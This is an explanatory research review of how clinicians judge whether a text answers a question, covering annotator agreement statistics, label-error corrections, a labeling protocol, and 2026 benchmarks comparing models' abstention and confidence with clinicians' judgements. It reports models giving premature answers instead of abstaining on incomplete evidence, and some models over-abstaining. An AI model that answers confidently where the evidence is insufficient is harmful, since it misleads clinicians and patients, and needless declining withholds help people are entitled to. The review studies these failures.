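A physician who orders a scan sends the radiologist a referral with the patient's condition and the reason for the scan. Two annotators with medical knowledge each read the referral, with the rest of the report hidden, and wrote at least one question for every reason listed in it. If the reason was possible heart failure, they could ask about heart failure directly or about something it implies, such as an enlarged heart.

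This produced 3,074 questions. Two annotators then independently read the full report and marked the shortest span that answered each question. They could mark one span in the Findings and one in the Impression, or mark the question as unanswerable. Each question counts once per section, which gives 6,148 question-section pairs, of which 1,754 (29%) are unanswerable.

The same question can therefore be labeled answerable for one section and unanswerable for the other. Soni and colleagues give the example of a question about whether the outline of the heart had enlarged. The Findings contain the answer, "enlarged in size", but the Impression doesn't mention the heart's size. Anyone who tests a model on RadQA should show it only the section that the label describes, or merge the two labels. Otherwise a correct answer from the Findings could count as a false answer. Sinha and McDonald used 614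 test questions, or about six per report, which is the rate for question-section pairs, so some of the 154 unanswerable ones may have an answer in the other section.

The annotators met to reconcile their answers after every 10 reports at first and later after every 100. Before reconciling, they had given exactly the same answer for 50.4% of the pairs, and their average word-overlap F1 was 69.3. Agreement improved little with practice, from an F1 of 68.0 on the first 100 reports to 69.5 on the rest.

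Soni and colleagues sorted 100 of the disagreements by type. Some belong to more than one.

| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One annotator marked a span and the other marked "unanswerable" | 27% |
| At least one missed relevant clinical information | 25% |
| One included extra information related to the question | 21% |
| At least one left out a needed detail, such as which vein a line was in | 18% |
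| One included extra information unrelated to the question | 16% |
| Slip in selecting the text | 1% |

The two annotators disagreed on about half of the pairs, mostly about which words to mark. If 27% of those disagreements were about answerability, the annotators gave opposite verdicts on about 13% of all pairs. Because the sample was small, the figure could be from 10% to 18%.

Two of these cases show how the annotators disagreed. One question was about fluid in the interstitial spaces, which are inside the lung tissue. One annotator marked "pleural fluid layering on the right", but pleural fluid collects outside the lung, so the final label was "unanswerable". The other question was whether an X-ray showed consolidated lungs, meaning lungs with fluid or other material in the air spaces. One annotator found no answer, while the other marked a phrase about patchy opacities at both lung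 bases. The final label was "answerable".

### Whether medical knowledge may fill gaps

A reader without medical training would have gotten many RadQA labels wrong. In a sample of 100 answerable questions, 73 required medical or general knowledge to connect the question with the answer. For example, the answer to "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?" was "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities", and the report contained neither "infiltrates" nor "lung".

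Telling clinicians to use only the text is therefore too vague. A more workable rule lets them use medical knowledge to interpret the text but not to add facts about the patient. Under this rule, a clinician could recognize that opacities are infiltrates or that a white cell count of 15.2 is high, but could not infer that a patient on metformin has diabetes.

It is still hard to decide whether some questions are answerable. One RadQA question asks about an obstruction in the lungs, and the accepted answer is an opacity "consistent with atelectasis/pneumonia". Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, which an obstruction can cause, but the report doesn't mention an obstruction. A strict annotator could reasonably have called the question unanswerable.

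For a 2008 challenge, i2b2 asked two obesity experts whether each patient record showed obesity or any of 15 related conditions. Each expert gave one verdict based strictly on the text, with "unmentioned" as an option, and an "intuitive" verdict that could draw on what the text implied. Agreement was higher on the textual verdicts for 13 of the 16 conditions.

| Condition | Kappa, textual | Kappa, intuitive |
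|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| High blood pressure | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Acid reflux (GERD) | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Venous insufficiency | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the verdicts had different options and the organizers left some records out. Still, the gaps are large for conditions such as acid reflux, which a doctor might infer from a prescription.

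In answers to participants' questions, i2b2 (2008) called the line between textual and intuitive verdicts "hazy". The doctors had decided that anything requiring thought was not explicit, so a verdict was intuitive if it required calculating a patient's body mass index from height and weight. But the organizers believed that a stated blood pressure was explicit evidence of hypertension, even though a reader has to know which pressures are high.

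### When missing information doesn't matter

Annotators can also be too quick to call a question unanswerable when the text leaves something out. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. It used 16 clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's findings and compare the total with a threshold.

One of them is CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and a previous stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

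Suppose a note describes a 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke, but doesn't record whether he has heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. The stroke gives him 2 points and his age adds none. His total is 2 if he has none of the other conditions and 5 if he has all three. Every possible total reaches the threshold, so we can tell from the note that he is at high risk. If the note didn't mention the stroke either, the total could be anything from 0 to 5 and the question would be unanswerable.

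In general, let *S*min and *S*max be the lowest and highest totals that the text allows, and let *T* be the threshold. The text answers the question if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*, and does not answer it if *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max. The annotator has to consider every possible value of the missing items, including unlikely ones.

One physician wrote and checked all 94 cases. The labels follow from a rule, but they still need a second reader. For the man with the stroke, the paper mistakenly gives the range as 3 to 5. The error doesn't change the verdict, but with a threshold of 3 it would have caused an open question to be labeled as settled.

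With a plain prompt, the eight models, the newest from late 2025, correctly identified 80% to 100% of the cases where the incomplete text was enough to answer the question, but only 11% to 64% of the cases where it was not. Most of their errors came from assuming values for the missing items. For example, Gemini 3 Pro classified a patient's pancreatitis as not severe, although four test results were missing and three abnormal ones would have made it severe. The models less often treated sufficient text as insufficient. GPT-5.2 did not answer whether a newborn's Apgar score was normal because the description left out muscle tone, even though the other items already added up to the 7 points needed.

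Watanabe and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases needless abstention. A prompt that stressed the danger of mistakes made all eight models better at recognizing open questions, and six of them did no worse on the settled ones. However, each model was tested on fewer than 35 cases of each kind, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also assume that clinicians would score 100%, but they didn't test any.

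Such questions are also a problem for an extractive system because the note about the man with the stroke, for example, has no "high risk" span to extract. The instructions should tell annotators whether to mark "previous stroke" as the answer or leave out questions that need a calculation.

### Answers in other words

Labels can also be wrong when a program assigns them by searching the text for the reference answer. BioASQ is an annual competition in answering biomedical questions from research abstracts. In *External features enriched model for biomedical question answering*, Xu, Rong and colleagues (2021) found that the exact reference answer was missing from the passages for more than a fifth of the short-answer test questions. They divided these questions into two groups.

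A question is weakly unanswerable if the passage gives the answer in another form. For example, one question asks which phosphatase (a type of enzyme) the drug LB-100 inhibits. The reference answer is "Protein phosphatase 2A", but the passage has only the abbreviation "PP2A". A question is strongly unanswerable if answering it requires combining several parts of the text, doing a calculation or using outside knowledge.

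| Year | Test questions | Weakly unanswerable | Strongly unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 161 | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 2019 | 162 | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| 2020 | 151 | 7.9% | 13.8% |

The weakly unanswerable questions are answerable under the definition used for abstention, because the text supports the answer and the system can copy "PP2A". Some strongly unanswerable questions have answers spread over two sentences, so the text supports the answer but no single span contains it. Others need outside knowledge, and the system should abstain on those. Annotators should record which kind each question is, because a system that can combine sentences should answer the first kind.

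### Partial answers

The question "Which antibiotic did she get, and for how many days?" is only partly answerable from a hospital note that names ceftriaxone but omits how long she took it. Asai and Choi noted that real questions can be partly answerable like this, whereas the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were designed to be clearly unanswerable. If annotators can only answer yes or no when asked whether the note answers the question, two careful clinicians could disagree about the antibiotic question without either having misread the note.

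Cohen and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 for questions about a clinic visit. A 5 means the transcript clearly contains the answer, a 3 means the answer takes mild inference, and a 0 means no plausible source has it. This scale keeps more information than a yes-or-no label, but someone still has to choose a cut-off before calculating error rates. It also combines different things, because a 2 means the answer is usually in outside records, which describes the type of question more than the particular transcript. A separate "partly answered" verdict, with a note of what is missing, is easier to apply.

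A question can be answerable even if the text is uncertain. If a note says that the patient may have pneumonia, the answer to copy for "Does she have pneumonia?" is "may have pneumonia". The i2b2 experts had a separate "questionable" verdict for such cases.

### From several verdicts to one label

One person's judgment of whether a text answers a question isn't reliable enough to use alone. Asai and Choi calculated that two annotators of Natural Questions agreed 78.9% of the time on whether a page answered a question. A team that uses several annotators needs a rule for combining their judgments, and the choice of rule can change the label.

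For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues took a majority vote on the test questions and resolved ties in favor of answering. In *Attribute or Abstain*, a study of question answering over long documents, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) were stricter. They labeled a question unanswerable only if every annotator agreed, though they allowed one to disagree when there were more than three. *SCARE* kept only questions on which all three annotators agreed.

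The table shows what these rules do to a borderline question that each annotator has a 70% chance of calling unanswerable, assuming the annotators decide independently.

| Annotators | Labeled unanswerable by majority vote | Labeled unanswerable by Buchmann and colleagues' rule | Kept if the verdict must be unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 37% |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| 5 | 84% | 53% | 17% |

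With three annotators, the majority vote is more than twice as likely as the stricter rule to label the question unanswerable. Under the stricter rule, adding a fourth annotator nearly doubles the chance of that label. If some questions in a dataset have three annotators and others have five, they are therefore labeled by different standards.

Favoring "answerable" makes sense for long documents, where a reader can easily miss an answer. One annotator who finds an answer should outweigh two who don't. But that annotator may have marked text that only comes close to answering the question, as with the pleural fluid. Others can check a marked span, so having another clinician review it will usually give a better label than counting votes.

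Keeping only questions with unanimous labels makes the labels cleaner but the test easier, because it removes borderline questions that a system will still face in use. i2b2 also dropped the intuitive judgments on which its two experts disagreed, because it had nobody to break the tie. It rightly kept these cases separate from "unmentioned", since disagreement about a record doesn't mean that the record lacks the information.

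### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two clinicians who both call most questions answerable will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of questions on which the clinicians agree. P_e is the share on which we would expect them to agree if each gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them to questions at random.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare agreement measures on invented sets of 100 items. Here are three of those sets, with the two verdicts relabeled "answerable" and "unanswerable".

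| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say answerable | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Only the first clinician says answerable | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second clinician says answerable | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Both say unanswerable | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement (P_o) | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

In the first set, one clinician calls 49 questions answerable and the other 46. By chance, both would say "answerable" for 0.49 × 0.46, or 22.5%, of the questions and "unanswerable" for 0.51 × 0.54, or 27.5%. P_e is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

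In the second set they also agree on 85 questions, but one calls 90 answerable and the other 85. The agreement expected by chance, P_e, rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Kappa falls to 0.07 / 0.22, or 0.32, because chance alone would produce most of the agreement.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to appear when one verdict makes up more than about 60% of all verdicts, as "answerable" does in RadQA. A common remedy is AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answerable verdicts. This estimate shrinks as the verdicts become more uneven, so AC1 stays high. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using kappa's usual verbal grades, such as "substantial", for AC1.

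*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.96 for three medically trained reviewers who agreed on 29 of 30 questions. If they all answered "yes" on those 29, kappa would have been about −0.01. Neither figure shows whether the reviewers could recognize unsuitable questions, because the sample had hardly any.

When clinicians judge answerability, a low kappa is often a useful warning. In the third set, AC1 is 0.89 even though the clinicians never agreed that a question was unanswerable. A test of abstention depends on questions they agree are unanswerable, so a high AC1 on its own is misleading.

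Reporting agreement on each verdict separately is more informative. For "unanswerable", agreement is twice the number of questions that both clinicians called unanswerable, divided by the total number of "unanswerable" verdicts they gave. It is 90/105 (86%) in the first set, 10/25 (40%) in the second and zero in the third. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study in which medical students judged answers to patients' questions, reports raw agreement alongside kappa for a similar reason.

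Soni and colleagues don't report kappa for RadQA, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. If the annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of pairs and each called 29% unanswerable, kappa was about 0.67. Given the small sample of disagreements, it could have been anywhere from 0.56 to 0.77.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set has 2,000 questions labeled answerable, but 5% of them are actually unanswerable. A system declines to answer 8% of the truly answerable questions and 85% of the unanswerable ones.

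- Of the 1,900 questions that the text does answer, it declines 152.
- Of the 100 mislabeled questions, it declines 85.

The system declined 237 of the 2,000 questions, so its measured over-abstention rate is 11.9%, not 8%. More than a third of those 237 abstentions were correct. A perfect system would still have a measured over-abstention rate of 5%.

The distortion is larger for systems that are better at abstaining, so it can reverse a comparison.

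| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines truly answerable questions | 8% | 10% |
| Declines truly unanswerable questions | 85% | 40% |
| Measured over-abstention rate | 11.9% | 11.5% |

System A is better on both kinds of question, yet system B appears to over-abstain less.

Questions wrongly labelled unanswerable inflate the false-answer rate in the same way. If 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable have an answer, as in the sample from SQuAD 2.0, system A's measured rate is 0.93 × 15% + 0.07 × 92%, or 20.4%, instead of 15%.

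A team that knows both error rates in its labels can correct for them. Let *a* be the share of "answerable" labels that are wrong and *u* the share of "unanswerable" labels that are wrong. If the system declines a share *m*_A of the questions labeled answerable and *m*_U of those labeled unanswerable, then

true over-abstention rate = [(1 − u) × m_A − a × m_U] / (1 − a − u)

For system A this gives (0.93 × 0.1185 − 0.05 × 0.796) / 0.88, which is 8%.

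The correction depends on accurate estimates of *a* and *u*. If clinicians recheck 100 "answerable" labels and find 5 wrong, the true share of wrong labels could be from 2% to 11%, which would put system A's corrected rate between about 3% and 10%. The formula also assumes that the system treats mislabeled questions like any others. In practice, they may be near misses that fooled the annotator and will fool the system too. If system A declined only half of them, its measured rate would be 10.1%.

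Clinicians need to recheck the questions the system answered as well as those it declined. If they recheck only the declined questions, the over-abstention rate can fall but not rise, because they never find the wrong labels on the answered questions.

### A labeling protocol

1. **Write the rule before collecting labels.** State that medical knowledge may explain the text but not add facts about the patient. Include worked examples of an abbreviation, a drug without a stated reason, a clinical score with missing items, and a yes-or-no question on which the text is silent.
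2. **Collect questions from clinicians who haven't read the text.** Give them what they would have at that point in their work, such as a referral.
3. **Show the judges exactly what the system will read.** If it reads one section of a report, so should they. Don't show them the system's answer, which could sway them.
4. **Have two clinicians judge every question independently.** Offer four verdicts: answered, partly answered, not answered, and question unclear. For the first two, they mark the supporting words. For "not answered", they mark the closest near miss, if there is one.
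5. **Ask separately whether they could answer from medical knowledge.** This gives them somewhere to put "type 2 diabetes" for the metformin question, so they are less likely to call it answered.
6. **Start with about 100 questions, then discuss every disagreement and revise the rule.** When Asai and Choi did this while sorting questions by why they had no answer, agreement on new questions rose from about 70% to over 90%. RadQA's annotators improved much less at choosing spans, so measure agreement again on new questions.
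7. **Give disagreements to a third clinician.** That person should see both verdicts and the marked words, and write a one-line reason. Keep the original verdicts, because reconciled labels no longer show which questions were hard.
8. **Decide in advance how the verdicts become labels.** Use the same number of judges for every question. Choose whether "partly answered" counts as answerable, and calculate the system's error rates both ways. Do the same with and without the disputed questions.
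9. **Publish the full table of the first two clinicians' verdicts.** Give kappa and the agreement on each verdict separately, all calculated before anyone reconciled them.
10. **Recheck a random sample of the final labels.** Use clinicians who took no part in the first round, and sample "answerable" and "unanswerable" labels separately. Report the corrected error rates beside the measured ones, with the range that the size of the sample allows.

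## Comparing clinicians' judgements with models' abstention and confidence

Once clinicians have judged which questions a text answers, a developer can check whether a model abstains where clinicians would and whether its confidence drops on questions clinicians disagree about. Several studies from 2026 compare abstention, mostly on exam questions rather than clinical notes, but hardly any compare confidence.

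### Exam questions with a key fact removed

Machcha and colleagues built the MedAbstain benchmark from medical exam questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the fact most needed to find the answer, and rewrote the question without it. In some versions, the researchers also added an option to abstain.

For 50 of these questions, annotators judged whether a human expert would abstain (defer, ask for more information or order tests). They gave a verdict on 49, and thought an expert would abstain on 38 of those. The table compares their verdicts with the choices of a model from the Qwen family.

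| | An expert would abstain | An expert could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

The model's precision was 71% (5/7) and its recall was 13% (5/38). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The counts support the claim about failing to abstain, because even with so few cases the true recall is probably between 6% and 27%.

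These figures don't support the claim about unnecessary abstention. The measured precision was 71%, but the true precision could be anywhere from 36% to 92%. An expert would abstain on 78% of the questions, so about 78% of abstentions made at random would be correct, and 71% is no better than that. The model abstained on 18% of the questions that an expert could answer and 13% of those that an expert would decline, so there is no sign that it could tell them apart.

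The account of the evaluation doesn't say whether the annotators were clinicians, how many there were or how often they agreed. They were also predicting what an expert would decide, which is different from experts deciding themselves. And the prompt may have discouraged abstaining, since it told the model to make its "best effort" to select the one correct option.

After GPT-4.1-mini removed the fact it identified as most important, the annotators thought 11 of the questions (22%) were still answerable, about three times the rate of mislabeled questions in SQuAD 2.0. A developer who makes unanswerable questions for extractive question answering by deleting a sentence from a note could easily have the same problem.

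### Physicians and models grading the same answers

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, a benchmark of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use, each with one gap to fill. Five language models filled the gaps. Ten physicians then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten graded the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and another joined when there was no majority. Nine language models, including the five that had written the answers, graded all the answers under the same criteria.

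Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. They agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters) of 0.208. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709.

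The table shows how often the graders abstained, with questions grouped by the physicians' average difficulty rating.

| Grader | Easiest | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

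Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall. The two that agreed most closely with the physicians never abstained, although even Gemini 3 Flash differed from the majority on 12% of the answers in the shared set. The two that abstained most, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, were the worst graders.

Philipp and colleagues caution that the comparison was not a matched test of calibration, so it does not establish that physicians know their limits and models don't. The physicians' figures summarize ten individual rates, while each model's figure is a single rate over all its verdicts. Under the criteria, graders were to abstain if they lacked expertise, not if their risk of error passed a certain level. The number of abstentions also doesn't show whether graders abstained on answers they would have misjudged, which a risk-coverage curve would show.

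There are other reasons for caution. A neurologist has good reason to abstain on a question about childhood illness, but a language model has no specialty, so the instruction means something different for it. Physicians also varied widely, with the middle half abstaining on 7% to 41% of answers to the hardest questions. The same physicians also rated the questions' difficulty. Someone who doesn't know a topic is likely to rate the question hard and also abstain, which would make difficulty ratings and abstention rise together.

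MedQADE's questions come without a passage, so they test medical knowledge rather than answerability. Its design is still a good starting point because people and models judged the same items by the same criteria.

### Models that almost never abstain

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced *MedQAbstain*, a benchmark of medical exam questions in which abstaining is always right because the correct option has been deleted. The researchers added the option "I abstain" and presented it to the models as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. In that case the models had no evidence to misjudge, and they more likely picked an answer because they were shown a list of options.

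Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They deleted the correct option from half of 990 exam questions and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still picked a wrong option on 53% to 82% of the altered questions. A prompt that encouraged abstaining reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. With that prompt, four of the models lost only about one point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. Grok 3's error rate on the altered questions fell the most, from 75% to 29% on one dataset, but it lost more accuracy on the unaltered ones.

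Handler and colleagues also used 861 open-ended health questions, including some where physicians had judged that the model needed more context. The models answered these prematurely 73% to 96% of the time when the question didn't sound urgent, compared with 5% to 36% when it did. When the context was sufficient, they asked for clarification or referred the person elsewhere in 3.5% of cases. Language models scored the responses, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between urgent and ordinary questions is large. The models seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information.

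### Deciding, asking or deferring

"Abstain" can mean that one more fact would settle the matter, or that a clinician should take over. Yang and Wu (2026) separated the two in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. They showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic patient cases, without saying how much was missing. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

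At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more information in 50%. A complete record doesn't always settle a diagnosis, so Qwen's behavior may not be over-abstention, even though it looks like it.

Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two choices, diagnose or abstain.

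| Result for Qwen, out of 200 | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra choices, Qwen corrected or withdrew 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, but it made almost as many new mistakes on other cases. It lost 43 of its 105 right diagnoses and gained 15 right ones on cases where it had abstained. The totals imply that only one of the 14 became right and the other 13 became deferrals.

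Yang and Wu had no clinicians' verdicts on when a model should ask or defer, so their results don't establish which model behaved best. When a model is given 25% of the evidence, deferring might be sensible in one case and unnecessary in another.

### Unanswerable questions about long histories

Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, used a task much closer to question answering over clinical notes. They asked four small open models 1,000 questions about the histories of 100 patients, which were written as synthetic dialogues based on real hospital records and averaged about 30 admissions and 35,000 tokens each. For 286 of the questions, the history did not support the premise, but the questions were built from admissions that almost fit it.

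The table gives average accuracy by how much of the history the model saw. On an unanswerable question, the model had to reject the premise or say that the history didn't support an answer.

| What the model saw | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Unanswerable, without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.8% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| Most recent admissions | 44.3% | 30.7% | 21.2% |
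| Retrieved excerpts | 61.9% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Retrieved facts | 50.2% | 33.5% | 23.9% |
| Retrieved excerpts and facts | 63.1% | 30.9% | 25.4% |

The last column leaves out Mistral because it distorts the averages. With the full history, Mistral gave a valid response to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and with shorter texts it abstained far more often than the other models. Without Mistral, the shorter texts still have an advantage, but a smaller one. A long history contains more passages that resemble an answer. But a shorter selection may also leave out the near miss, which would make the question easier.

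Two language models that judged the responses agreed on only 79% of them, and nobody checked either model's judgements against those of clinicians. Akinrele and colleagues also don't report how many answerable questions the models declined to answer.

Larger models have the same tendency on real records. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 systems 750 cases to decide and tools for searching hospital records. The systems could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Every system was more likely to give a firm verdict on an undecidable case than to decline a decidable one. The best system matched 76.1% of the reference verdicts. A group of models had set these using criteria that clinicians had checked, and clinicians reviewed a subset.

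### Why some models abstain too little and others too much

The Mayo Clinic system had the opposite fault of abstaining too often. The table compares it with three of the other tests.

| Test | Output | Source of the unanswerable questions | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic system, fine-tuned on clinical notes | Span or "no answer" | A program, using drugs the note never mentions | 0.1% | At most 11–15% |
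| Sinha and McDonald's 13 general models | Span and a flag | Physicians who hadn't read the report | 17.5% on average | 11.7% on average |
| Handler and colleagues, exam questions | One option or abstain | Deleting the right option | 53–82% | Not reported |
| Akinrele and colleagues | Free text | Premises that almost fit the history | 67–85%, counting failed responses | Not reported |

The format explains some of the difference. A list of options encourages guessing, while "no answer" is a normal output for a span extractor. A model's behavior in one format also doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another. Claude Opus 4.7 picked a wrong option more often than any other model on the altered exam questions, but it complied least often of the five when physicians wrote requests designed to provoke unsafe advice.

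Training also affects abstention. Most of the Mayo Clinic system's training windows were labeled "no answer", while the general models had no such training for these tasks. Yet Qwen and Gemini behaved very differently with the same cases and instructions, so at least some general models do abstain.

The source of the unanswerable questions may matter most. Models could identify the Mayo Clinic negatives from missing drug names, and EHRSQL, a set of questions for hospital databases, has a similar shortcut. According to *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), the unanswerable questions in one batch came from about 16 short templates with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable ones were full questions. A model could do well on that batch by checking question length, but near misses have no such clue.

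None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. The radiology test most closely resembles how hospitals would use extractive question answering, and on it the general models made both kinds of error at moderate rates.

### The comparison nobody has published

As of December 2026, no published study appears to plot a model's confidence against the share of clinicians who say a text answers a question. Such a plot would show whether the model is less certain on questions that divide clinicians.

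The closest comparison is in diagnosing skin conditions. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three models photographs from 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their ratings were too high given how often the dermatologists agreed with their diagnoses, and were almost unrelated to case difficulty.

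Dolphin and Knowles also left out one of three dermatologists at a time and compared both that dermatologist and the model with the other two. The omitted dermatologist's top diagnosis matched the others' consensus 28.6% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash's matched 29.1%. This comparison is useful because 29.1% would look like a serious failure without the human figure. However, the cases were harder than usual because the researchers could use only those where they could tell which dermatologist had given which diagnosis.

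### How to run it

A matched comparison for clinical notes could follow the labeling protocol above, with these changes and additions.

1. **Choose about 200 questions before running any model.** Include near misses, and make sure that answerable and unanswerable questions look alike in length and wording.
2. **Give clinicians and models the same task.** Both see the same text, the same rule about using medical knowledge, and the question "Does this text answer this question?"
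3. **Have ten clinicians judge every question, not two.** They answer only yes or no, and say whether they are sure. A separate option covers questions outside their expertise.
4. **Record the model's probability that the text answers the question.** For a span extractor, this comes from the scores for "no answer" and for the spans. For a language model, it is the probability of "true" in the answerability flag. If the developer can't see probabilities, running the prompt 50 times and counting the results gives an estimate. Record confidence in the span itself separately.
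5. **Plot the model's probability against the share of clinicians who said yes.** Show each question as a point and add a curve of averages. Repeat the plot after recalibrating the model on other questions, since the probabilities may only need rescaling.
6. **Leave out one clinician at a time.** Compare how well the model and the other nine clinicians predict that person's verdicts.

Ten clinicians is a large panel, but smaller panels are more likely to miss disagreement. If 70% of clinicians would call a question answerable, all three members of a panel would call it answerable 34% of the time, but all ten members of a larger panel would do so only 3% of the time. If ten clinicians each judged 200 questions at two minutes per question, they would need about 67 hours in total.

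Every clinician should judge every question because some clinicians are stricter than others. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three reviewers rated the same 100 answers to clinical questions and judged 65, 46 and 39 correct. If different clinicians judge different questions, a lenient one can make a question look more answerable than it is.

### Ten invented questions

Suppose ten clinicians read the hospital note about the woman with pneumonia. The table gives their invented verdicts on ten questions and the probability that each of two invented models assigns to "answerable".

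| Question | Clinicians who say yes | Majority label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the doctors stop lisinopril? | 10 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| What did the X-ray show? | 10 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Which antibiotic did she get? | 10 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Was her white cell count high on arrival? | 9 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| How many days was she in the hospital? | 7 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.70 |
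| Why did she get ceftriaxone? | 6 | answerable | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Did she already have high blood pressure? | 4 | unanswerable | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Why does she take metformin? | 3 | unanswerable | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| What was her white cell count when she went home? | 1 | unanswerable | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Does she smoke? | 0 | unanswerable | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Model A is almost perfectly calibrated when judged by the majority label. It is 98% confident in each label and always right, so its Brier score is 0.0004, much better than model B's 0.052. But model A is equally confident about the lisinopril question, on which all the clinicians agreed, and the ceftriaxone question, on which they split six to four.

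Scoring the models against each clinician's verdict reverses the result. Let *p* be the model's probability for a question, *v* one clinician's verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *s* the share of clinicians who said yes. Then

average of (p − v)² = average of (p − s)² + average of s(1 − s)

The last term measures disagreement among the clinicians. It is 0.108, and no model can reduce it. The other term is 0.046 for model A and almost zero for model B, so their total scores are 0.154 and 0.108. Predicting one clinician's vote from the other nine would score 0.133, better than model A. Model B beats that only because its invented probabilities copy the votes.

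On the plot, model A's curve would have two points. When the model gives 0.98, an average of 87% of the clinicians say yes, and when it gives 0.02, 20% do. The curve is flatter than the diagonal, so the model is overconfident relative to the clinicians.

A large test with one randomly chosen clinician per question would also reveal this overconfidence, because the average verdicts would still be near 87% and 20%. But detecting a subtler fault requires several verdicts per question. A third model might give 0.87 to each of the first six questions and 0.20 to each of the other four. It would look perfectly calibrated to the single verdicts, even though it would be just as confident about ceftriaxone as about lisinopril.

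The difference affects which questions the system answers. If a false answer is four times as bad as an over-abstention, the system should answer only when the probability that the question is answerable is above 0.8, assuming it would pick the right span. At this threshold, model A answers the first six questions, while model B answers four of them and declines the two about ceftriaxone and the length of stay.

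### Settling the disagreements

A vote share can't show why clinicians disagreed, so someone has to find out why before treating model B as the better model. *VeriFact* (2025), which checked statements about patients against their records, used a suitable procedure. Three clinicians judged each statement, and two more physicians judged the 478 on which the three had disagreed. If those two also disagreed, they discussed the statement with another physician until they reached a consensus.

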